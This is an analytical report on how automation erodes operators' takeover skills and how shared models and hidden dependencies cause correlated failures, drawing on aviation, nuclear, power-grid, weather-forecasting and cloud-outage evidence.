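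The pilots were still good at handling the controls, though only two said they at least sometimes practised without either the autopilot or the flight director (a display that tells pilots how to steer). During arrivals without either, the 16 pilots strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, but that difference could easily be chance.

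Partial automation was sometimes worse than none. After an abandoned landing, when pilots have a lot to do quickly, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds while steering by hand to the flight director's commands, compared with 6% without the flight director.

They did much worse at navigation. A 747's flight computer normally follows the whole route and sets up each stage. Without it, the pilots had to tune radio beacons, consult charts and work out what came next, and none had kept in practice. Almost all could still operate the radio equipment, but many lost track of the flight. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one of the 16 finished without an error.

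The researchers also created three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned the pilots about them.

| Faulty reading | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude, on the pilot's own instrument | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading, on the pilot's own instrument | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
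| Airspeed, throughout the cockpit | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

In the airspeed test, all but one of the pilots set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added power. The test would have looked like a success if the researchers had counted only correct diagnoses.

About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was available, and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow the automation's work keep their skills. But the correlation could also mean that some people concentrate badly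 and therefore make more mistakes, however much they have practised recently.

The study has other limits. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so they had to infer that skills had declined. The copilot in the simulator followed orders but, unlike a real colleague, did not point out mistakes.

An earlier experiment supports Casner and colleagues. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they got worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. In both studies, the pilots had first learned to fly by hand. People who learn the job with the automation already running may have less skill to keep.

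### Experiments in which the automation breaks down

Researchers can separate the effect of automation from other causes by giving people different amounts of it and then making it fail. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, shares three authors with a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on different amounts of automation. Across those experiments, more automation improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

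Across 16 experiments in the meta-analysis, the average rank correlation between the amount of automation and routine performance was +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after a complete breakdown, the average correlation between the amount of automation and their performance was −0.34. More automation made the takeover worse in five of the nine, and most of the others found no effect.

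The trade-off seemed strongest when software went from only analysing information to also choosing actions. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to come from only two experiments.

These correlations show how consistently performance changed, not how much, so they don't give the failure rate required for the handover calculation. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. People who have just learned a task for an experiment have no old skill to lose, so the result is mainly evidence about awareness and attention.

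### Nuclear crews who handled failures just as well

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect in professionals. Licensed nuclear crews followed realistic procedures in a full control room simulator. They used a computer system to test the plant's pressure relief system, either doing the steps manually or using one of three levels of automation. In the failure scenario, a valve didn't close.

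The crews' awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers did not find the expected drop in workload or harm to the crews' handling of failures.

Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed while the support software kept working, so the study didn't test what happens when people lose the automation they depend on. They also question the awareness measure, which relied on operators' judgments of how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and didn't measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings of how far "out of the loop" they felt did follow the predicted pattern.

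The objection about the valve is valid for a test of the lumberjack effect, but it matters less for deciding how to run a control room. Many handovers begin with a fault in the equipment rather than in the automation. In Microsoft's outage, for example, the traffic-management software worked as designed and still couldn't cope with the failing servers. For handovers like that, the nuclear experiment is somewhat reassuring. In the AWS outage, the software that maintained the address records broke down, so experiments in which the automation fails are a closer match.

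In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) use three aviation safety events to challenge the definition of automation failure, which they argue is so narrow that it limits what such models can explain. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would make results from students on simplified tasks a poor guide to performance in a power plant. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few professionals in realistic settings and consider it an open question whether the effect occurs there.

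### From cockpits to other control rooms

None of the experiments tested operators in power grids, cloud services or trading, so applying the results to them requires inference. The nuclear study comes closest to a grid control room, since its crews were professionals using realistic procedures. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator who is tired of alerts and short of time, and accepts an unsafe switching recommendation because it looks routine. They use the case to explain their framework and did not measure how often operators do this.

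If the difference between analysing and choosing actions matters as much as the meta-analysis suggests, power grids, cloud services and trading face different risks. Most AI on power grids still forecasts or flags problems and leaves the choice of action to people. A cloud agent that recommends a remedy is choosing an action, even if an engineer carries it out. Trading programs both choose and carry out their actions.

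A trading firm, however, can often avoid a difficult takeover by stopping trading. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, because then nobody has to control a failing process by hand. A firm can do this if it can cancel its orders, though the market then loses a buyer. A grid operator can't stop, because it must keep matching supply to demand. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought designers needed a reliable automatic response. If they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

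### Measuring readiness to take over

A company can measure its operators' readiness by switching off the automation in a simulator and introducing a fault. It can record how long they take to diagnose the fault, how long they take to begin the right action, and how often they regain control before serious damage occurs. To test awareness, an instructor can pause the simulator and ask which lines are overloaded or which valves are open.

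Whether operators can take over depends on how much time they have as well as on their skill. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew needs seven minutes to find the cause of an overload and three more to start reducing it. The crew succeeds if the power line can carry the overload for 12 minutes. If the company then runs the line closer to its limit, the same fault might leave only eight minutes, and the same crew would fail. A company can therefore make its operators less ready by using up spare capacity, even if they lose no skill.

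Outage reports contain similar timings for real failures. For example, AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to trace the DynamoDB failure, and Microsoft took three hours to find out why its gateway was failing. Both faults were unfamiliar, so slow diagnosis alone doesn't show that the engineers had lost skill.

Real handovers may be too rare to measure the failure rate. In the earlier example with one handover a year, automation stopped being an improvement if operators failed 20% of the time. Operators with that failure rate would still have an 11% chance of passing ten drills in a row. For each failure rate, the table shows how many drills a company would need to run before operators' chance of passing them all fell below 5%.

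| Failure rate to rule out | Successful drills in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |

With one real handover a year, ruling out a 20% failure rate would take 14 years. A company with many crews could run 14 drills in a few weeks, but these would provide the same evidence only if the crews were equally able and the drills were as hard as real emergencies.

Drills are easier if operators know what to expect. In the cockpit study, pilots who said their airline's regular training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommended simulating rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. An unannounced drill with an unfamiliar fault tests whether operators can notice and diagnose the fault, as well as remember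 the procedure.

Rules on recent experience require recent practice, which doesn't guarantee a successful takeover. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots must have flown on instruments within the past six months to keep flying that way. Regulators can easily check compliance, but pilots could meet the rule while rarely practising the navigation that most of the 747 pilots got wrong.

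### Supervising AI agents

Bainbridge wrote that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. AI agents make such checking harder, because an agent may read thousands of log entries, use several tools and change its plan before a supervisor has understood the first step.

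*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that good oversight requires. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem the paper calls approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, because companies may train later models on data from this weakened oversight.

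The position paper draws on studies of older automation, programmers' accounts of their own work and early evidence from people who write essays with language models, not on an experiment of its own. These sources make the concern credible, but they don't show how quickly an engineer who supervises a cloud agent loses the ability to repair the service without the agent.

Better displays may help less with agents than with simpler automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. In another experiment, they did not find these benefits when the automation carried out the steps of a procedure, and they advise caution in applying the principle to agents.

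Mitchell and colleagues recommend making users stop and think at important points, rotating supervisors and protecting the skills people need to judge an agent's work. They note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. During minor incidents, a cloud company could have its engineers write down a diagnosis before they open the agent's. The engineers would get practice, and the company could track their skill between drills by comparing both diagnoses with the confirmed cause. In a major outage, the delay might do too much harm.

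### Restoring practice

Operators can regain some practice by doing some of the automated work themselves. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. The National Academies slides suggest having software support diagnosis and leaving decisions to people, but note that giving automation a smaller role reduces its benefits. For low-risk faults, a company could let an operator act first and have the software step in after a minute.

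Where live practice is too dangerous, operators need simulators, but these don't always have to be elaborate. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Operators need a dynamic simulator to learn to recognise faults that develop over time, and a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators might be effective for maintaining the mental skills that the pilots in their study had lost. If that holds for control rooms, much of the practice could be fairly cheap.

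No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore said training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence when the instructions did not cover a situation.

An AI tutor could help by varying the faults so that trainees can't memorise the answers, and by asking them to explain each diagnosis. Researchers already plant faults in test systems to grade cloud-repair agents, and engineers could practise on the same systems. But a tutor that advises too early would recreate the original problem, because people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves, as Bainbridge pointed out. To test this tutoring, a company could randomly assign crews to AI-tutored or ordinary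 training, then give both groups an unannounced fault several months later with the tutor and the automation switched off.

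## Can learned forecasting and control models fail together in extreme events?

Human operators do worst at faults they have never practised, and learned models tend to do worst in conditions missing from their training data. Companies can run many copies of one model, or several models trained on the same data. If ten grid operators rely on such models, a cold spell unlike any on record could cause errors at all ten on the same morning, when each was counting on the others for help.

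### Outside the training data

Where a learned model has no past examples to go on, its output depends on assumptions built into its design.

Suppose a region's electricity demand has risen by 1 gigawatt for each degree the temperature fell, from 50 gigawatts at 0°C to 60 at −10°C, the coldest temperature on record. One model fits a straight line to these data, and another averages demand on the past days with the most similar temperatures. At −20°C, the first predicts 70 gigawatts, while the second predicts at most 60 because an average can't exceed the highest demand in its data. If electric backup heaters switch on in extreme cold, actual demand might be 75 gigawatts. The predictions differ by at least 10 gigawatts, but both are too low because the records contain no day on which the heaters ran.

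A common training method also pushes forecasts in the same direction. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a city has an equal chance of reaching 34°C or 42°C, the best forecast by that measure is 38°C. If the temperature then reaches 42°C, the forecast from every model trained this way will be about four degrees too low, even if its data were perfect.

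A forecasting error becomes a control error when software acts on it. Suppose ten companies' battery controllers have learned from the same price history that the evening peak ends at eight. On an exceptionally cold night, demand stays high until midnight, but all ten controllers have emptied their batteries by eight.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten operators has a 1% chance of a bad forecast on an extreme day. If their failures are independent, five or more will fail together on about one in 41 million such days.

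Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to calculate how likely components are to fail together when their failures are not independent. The model assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables every component at once, and that the rest have separate causes. If each of ten operators has a probability p = 0.01 of failing on an extreme day, and β = 10%, the shared cause disables all ten with probability βp = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or about once in 1,000 extreme days.

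| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Five or more operators fail together |
|---|---|
| 0 | once in 41 million extreme days |
| 1% | once in 10,000 |
| 10% | once in 1,000 |
| 50% | once in 200 |
| 100% | once in 100 |

Each operator fails on 1% of extreme days in every row, so none of them could find β in its own record.

The beta-factor model is crude because its shared cause always disables every operator. Suppose instead that no operator fails on nine extreme days in ten, and that on the tenth each independently has a 10% chance of failing. Each operator's average failure rate is still 1%, and the correlation between two operators' failures is 0.09, almost the same as the 0.10 that the beta-factor model gives with β = 10%. But five or more operators now fail together on about one extreme day in 6,100, compared with about one in 1,000 under the beta-factor model. Both rates are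 far higher than the one in 41 million for independent failures, but they differ by a factor of six, so a measured correlation isn't enough to calculate the risk of collective failure.

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised a related problem they called algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which institutions use the same model and its errors become perfectly correlated across them.

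The same conflict can arise among grid operators. Suppose that ten operators use separate models that fail independently, each on 2% of extreme days, and that a vendor offers one that fails on 1%. Every operator halves its failures by switching. But if the vendor's model fails for all ten on the same days, five or more operators fail together once in 100 extreme days instead of once in 1.3 million. The switch increases the total expected harm if ten simultaneous failures do more than twice as much harm as ten separate ones, which is plausible for neighbouring grids that rely on each other's reserves.

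### Records that weather models miss

Weather forecasting is a good test of these ideas because researchers have decades of records and soon learn whether a forecast was right. Many AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Conventional models instead use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change.

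In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one version of the AI weather model FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another without any sample that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a version with a random quarter missing. They tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

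All three versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the two versions trained on strong storms reached Category 5. The version trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then barely recover. When the researchers started that version from storms already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it forecast that the storms would weaken. Nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

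The model did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from its training data. It could then forecast some Category 5 storms there, evidently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low central pressure did not help, because their physics is different. A model may therefore cope with an event that is new to a region if its training data include something that behaves the same way. The researchers tested only FourCastNet, so their expectation that other AI models would behave similarly is an inference.

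In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. They tested the models on weather in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for its location and calendar month. The AI models were mostly better at forecasting average weather, but the physics model was better on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all forecast horizons. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

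Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the AI models tend to err on the same events. Their evidence is weak because they measured whether the models' forecasts of records agreed, and correct forecasts also agree. A better test would check whether the AI models' errors correlate more with each other than with the physics model's errors.

### What changed in 2026

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that physics models are better at extremes, partly because the models being compared produce different kinds of forecast. ECMWF's high-resolution model calculates one possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as the real weather, while the AI models in the earlier comparison predict something close to an average of possible courses, which usually can't be as extreme. Counting only the days on which a record was broken also favours a model that predicts records too often, because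 its false alarms don't affect the score.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the scoring method affected whether AI models or a physics model performed better on 2022 data. The physics model tended to win when only observed extremes counted, while the AI models generally won under scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models missed more record-breaking extremes but raised fewer false alarms. A grid operator might still prefer the physics model, because unnecessary reserve costs money but a shortage can cause a blackout.

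Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give probabilities. Two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, predicted record heat better than ECMWF's physics ensemble at every horizon tested, up to five days. Of the heat records, 39–45% were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the physics ensemble, while 9–17% were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast and 11–21% were hotter than every WeatherGen forecast.

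In this comparison, the conventional forecasts failed together more often than the AI forecasts. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. The AI models' advantage was smaller when forecasts were checked against weather stations, where 50–52% of records exceeded every AI forecast and 62–63% exceeded every physics forecast. Results against ERA5 were mixed. The study covers only one year and one variable, temperature.

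The results for cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast storm position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But both that model and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, tended to understate peak winds in forecasts up to several days ahead, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. The two AI models differ in design, but both were first trained on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds. The researchers suspect that this early training still affects the forecasts, though their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. This is better evidence for a shared error than the agreement between forecasts that Zhang and colleagues measured.

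Performance also varies between kinds of extreme, so a good record on cold snaps is little evidence of skill on heatwaves. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics models overall but did worse on rare tracks with sudden turns. Zhang and colleagues said in a 2026 talk that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than the physics model on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

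### Demand forecasts in winter storms

Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to much of the United States in December 2022, and several grid operators underestimated demand at the same time. S&P Global (2023) reports that these operators normally aim to keep forecast errors to no more than 3%.

| Grid operator | Peak demand forecast | Explanations given |
|---|---|---|
| SPP (central US) | 9% too low | Too little past data on extreme wind chill |
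| ERCOT (Texas) | 8% too low | A software upgrade double-counted holidays; cold arrived deeper and faster than weather models predicted |
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and Midwest) | 8% too low | No past day combined such a fall in temperature with a holiday and a weekend |
| MISO (Midwest and South) | 5.5% too low | No December day in its data came close to the expected temperatures |

PJM and MISO both described models that depend on past data, so these were learned models in the broad sense, but neither specified whether they were neural networks or older statistical methods. SPP used both vendors' and internal systems. The evidence is therefore about models fitted to data in general, rather than recent AI.

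Published figures for PJM's forecast error vary. S&P Global puts peak demand on 23 December at roughly 140,500 megawatts against a forecast of 127,000, while the American Public Power Association, summarising PJM's own report, puts the peak at about 136,000. Sotkiewicz shows in a presentation on the storm that PJM's day-ahead forecast for the morning of 24 December was 8.6% too low.

The errors may have shared several causes, including weather forecasts that were too mild, the holiday and the lack of comparable days. ERCOT's case is harder to interpret because Itron, whose software forecasts about 65% of peak demand across nine North American grid operators, denied that its upgrade was at fault and said ERCOT had relied on other forecasts during the storm. New England's operator predicted its peak accurately. Its spokesperson said that the region relies less on electric heating and that its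 temperatures may have been closer to normal, which left the software with more relevant data.

Lost generation was a bigger problem than forecasting errors in Winter Storm Elliott. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found that, at the worst point, 90,500 megawatts of generation in the eastern grid were unexpectedly unavailable at once. Utilities in the southeast had to cut off more than 5,400 megawatts of demand, while PJM, MISO and SPP avoided this. But the forecasts may have made it harder for neighbours to plan on each other's help. PJM exported power to the Tennessee Valley Authority and two Duke utilities until its own emergency forced it to cut most exports.

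In the storm of January 2026, forecasts erred in the opposite direction. ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) says Texas demand was lower than originally forecast, partly because of cloud cover. RTO Insider's *PJM* (2026) reports that PJM also overestimated demand, with relatively high errors. Grid operators often forecast on the high side to make sure enough power plants are ready. When several do so at once, their errors are correlated, but the usual result is higher costs.

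### How independent are ten copies of a language model?

Weather and demand models are usually built for one task, but many companies' agents may run on the same general-purpose language model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly errors on forecasting questions were correlated between copies of the same model. The correlation averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model.

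If N forecasters have equally large errors and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten copies and a correlation of 0.68, this gives 1.4. Two truly independent forecasters of the same quality would be worth more than the ten copies. In a simulated market, ten copies together answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one working alone. That difference is within the margin of error, so it suggests that the extra copies brought no benefit, rather than that they did harm.

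Cloud operations could have the same problem. The two repair agents that misdiagnosed the disk fault in Clark and colleagues' study made the same mistake on every attempt, so rerunning either one to check its diagnosis would not have caught the error.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that estimates of excess agreement between models can fall almost to zero under a different baseline. Models often get the same questions wrong simply because some questions are hard, so an analyst who accounts for difficulty will find less monoculture than one who assumes every question is equally easy.

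Both kinds of agreement are dangerous for an operator. Switching half the operators to another model should help if the models share a defect, but operators need more reserve if the day is hard for every model.

### Trading models that held the same positions

Models can also fail together because their users hold similar positions. In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares lost heavily, although the overall US market moved much less. The funds had developed their models separately but held many of the same positions.

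The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type and inferred that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly. That moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then sold too. Much of the simulated strategy's loss reversed on 10 August. The explanation fits the price data but remains an inference because the funds' trading records are private.

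These funds' models may not have shared a forecasting error. Funds that sell the same shares at once push the price down, whereas weather models that miss a heatwave don't make it hotter. Similar models can therefore cause an extreme event as well as fail to predict it.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading more correlated. The Bank of England raised a similar concern in 2025. Both warnings describe scenarios, and the observed cases, August 2007 and the flash crash of 2010, involved older statistical and rule-based programs. Those cases make the mechanism credible but don't show that modern AI has strengthened it.

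### Making failures less alike

Replacing learned models with people would not guarantee independent errors. Human forecasters read the same weather forecasts and remember the same winters, and for many heat records, all 50 forecasts in ECMWF's physics ensemble missed the record. It is more useful to compare the errors of different methods. If physics models raise false alarms where AI models miss extremes, an operator who runs both can treat a large disagreement as a reason to hold more reserve.

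Neighbouring operators may also be able to use different models without losing average accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites earlier work which found that, for many tasks, equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about individual cases. Choosing different models from such a group helps only if they also differ on extreme days, and models trained on the same records may not.

Another remedy is to add extremes to the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest using climate simulations, which can produce many physically plausible events that no one has observed. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from real storms instead. They made small changes to the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The result was a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and a central pressure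 more than 20 hectopascals lower. But if every forecaster trains on the same synthetic storms, a mistake in the simulation can make their models fail together.

Hybrid models combine learned components with physical equations, which still apply beyond the range of past data. These models may help, but Sun and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Near the centre of a cyclone, wind and pressure in FourCastNet's forecasts didn't balance as physics requires, even in the version trained on all the data. That version still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the imbalance alone can't explain why the version trained without strong storms failed.

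An operator can also check whether today's conditions lie outside the training data. During Elliott, temperatures in parts of PJM's region fell by 29°F in 12 hours, compared with a previous record of 22°F. A simple range check could have flagged a forecast of that drop. Unusual combinations of conditions are harder to check for. When a model has hundreds of inputs, almost every day produces a combination that is not in the training data, so a check that flagged every new combination would raise constant alarms.

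Grid operators could adapt Sun and colleagues' experiment to their own demand models by removing the coldest days from the training data, retraining the models and forecasting those days. If neighbouring operators removed the same days and pooled their results, they could count how often their models failed together, which no operator can learn from its own error rate.

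## How are hidden shared dependencies found?

Neighbouring grid operators can test for joint forecasting errors because they know they rely on each other. But many organisations share a weakness without knowing it. Two banks may both depend on a supplier that neither has a contract with, and data centres with different owners may react to the same lightning strike in the same way. Three well-documented accidents each exposed a different kind of shared weakness: a common supplier, an internal service that repair tools also needed, and similar automatic settings in separately owned equipment.

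### A shared supplier

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers an update that made more than 8 million Windows systems crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update affected airlines, banks and health services, among others (Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*).

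The update exposed a latent defect, a fault that causes no harm until particular conditions occur. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a type of detection rule introduced in February 2024 had 21 input fields, while the software supplied only 20 values. Several earlier updates worked anyway because their 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts anything. One of the rules sent on 19 July set a specific condition for that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value past the end of its list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's tests had also used wildcards, and its validation program treated all 21 values as present. The product also contains machine-learning models, but engineers had written the rules in the faulty file.

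CrowdStrike's customers knew who their supplier was, but were less likely to know that one file could stop all their Windows machines at once, or which of their other suppliers ran the same software. Failover to a second data centre did not help if both sites received the file. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose where and when such updates install. A customer can now update its backup site after its main one, although the backup then goes without the newest protection for a time.

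Recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by 24 July the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%.

### Repair tools that needed the broken network

Facebook went offline on 4 October 2021. The company's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the failure to the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the network that joins its data centres. According to BTW Media, a secondary source, a command meant to assess that capacity disconnected the whole backbone, and a bug stopped an auditing tool from blocking the command.

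An automatic safeguard then made the failure visible to everyone. The locations that house Facebook's DNS servers announce to other networks that they are reachable. A location that loses its connection to the backbone marks itself unhealthy and withdraws its announcement. This works when one location has a problem, because users can reach another. That day all the locations withdrew their announcements, so nobody outside could reach the DNS servers, which were still running.

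The engineers' own tools also needed DNS, and Facebook says that losing it broke many of the programs they normally used to investigate and resolve outages. Their separate emergency connection to the data centres was down too, so the company had to send people to the sites. Such a dependency may not make failures more frequent, but it makes them last longer, so a count of incidents wouldn't reveal it.

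### Separate owners with similar settings

The third accident involved no common supplier or internal service. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment switched the line back on several times in case the fault had cleared, but the fault was permanent. Voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second and took local voltage down to between 25% and 40% of normal.

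Data centres use batteries and generators to protect their computers from voltage dips. Some also count the dips, and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute and stay on it until staff reconnect them by hand. In one event, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. This left it with too much power, so voltage and frequency rose, and operators switched off capacitors to bring the voltage down. The event did no serious damage.

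NERC found many variations in settings between vendors and owners, but enough data centres counted voltage dips in a similar way to produce one large loss of load. Each site's protection did its job by keeping the computers running. As POWER Magazine points out, a data centre's own event log doesn't show the resulting trouble on the grid as a problem.

PJM, the regional grid operator, places the event in Dominion Energy's zone in Virginia and reports a similar loss there in February 2025. A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when a fault on another line caused 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand to disconnect from the grid. That raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%, and operators restored the balance within nine minutes. The second disconnection shows that one site's protection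 can trigger another's by raising the grid's voltage, even if the two sites have different settings.

NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies did not predict such losses. Its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, asks grid companies to collect data centres' protection settings, install fault recorders and study the grid again when settings change. Companies had to report their progress but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

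Binding rules are closer. According to PJM, the federal regulator FERC ordered NERC in July 2026 to submit a first set by the end of the year, but requirements to stay connected during dips were expected only in 2027. Proposed standards passed their final ballot in October. They would cover computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC (Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's filings include rules on staying connected, prompted by the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

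The risk from shared settings depends on the combined size of the sites that use them. A size limit on individual sites keeps the paperwork manageable but can miss this risk. Forty hypothetical sites of 40 megawatts each could drop 1,600 megawatts together, even though each is below the limit.

### Why automation makes the links harder to see

In a simple system, an engineer decides which server a program will use and can write it down. A cloud program often uses a directory to find any working copy of the service it needs, and the directory may return a different copy each time. A diagram of the system's dependencies can therefore go out of date without anyone changing the design. AI agents that pick their tools as they work also make dependencies harder to map, because the tools they use vary with the task.

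A company with 20 suppliers that each have 20 suppliers of their own may depend on as many as 400 firms with which it has no contract. If a supplier switches to a cheaper service, the company's software can start to rely on one of these firms overnight.

Failover hides which path is in use. If software moves orders from one provider to another whenever the first slows down, customers notice nothing, and the company may run on its backup for weeks without realising it has no backup left. A backup path that software rarely uses leaves few traces, so engineers may not discover what it depends on until they need it.

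### Mapping methods and what they miss

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier questionnaires and registers | The firms a company pays, and sometimes their suppliers | Links that suppliers don't know about or won't disclose |
| Software bills of materials, which list a program's components | A library used in several products | Remote services, and data that arrives after installation |
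| Tracing live requests from service to service | The services that real requests used | Backup paths and repair tools that were idle at the time |
| Outside measurement of DNS and hosting | Companies that many websites have in common | Everything behind the public addresses |
| Fault-tree comparison of replicas | The smallest sets of failures that would stop every copy | Any link missing from the inventory |
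| Controlled disconnection | Links that nobody had written down | Conditions that the test didn't reproduce |

None of these methods would have been enough for all three accidents. A register would have listed CrowdStrike but not the missing value. A software bill of materials might have listed the right version of the program, but the dangerous file was configuration data that arrived later. Tracing users' requests at Facebook would not have covered the tools engineers use only in an outage.

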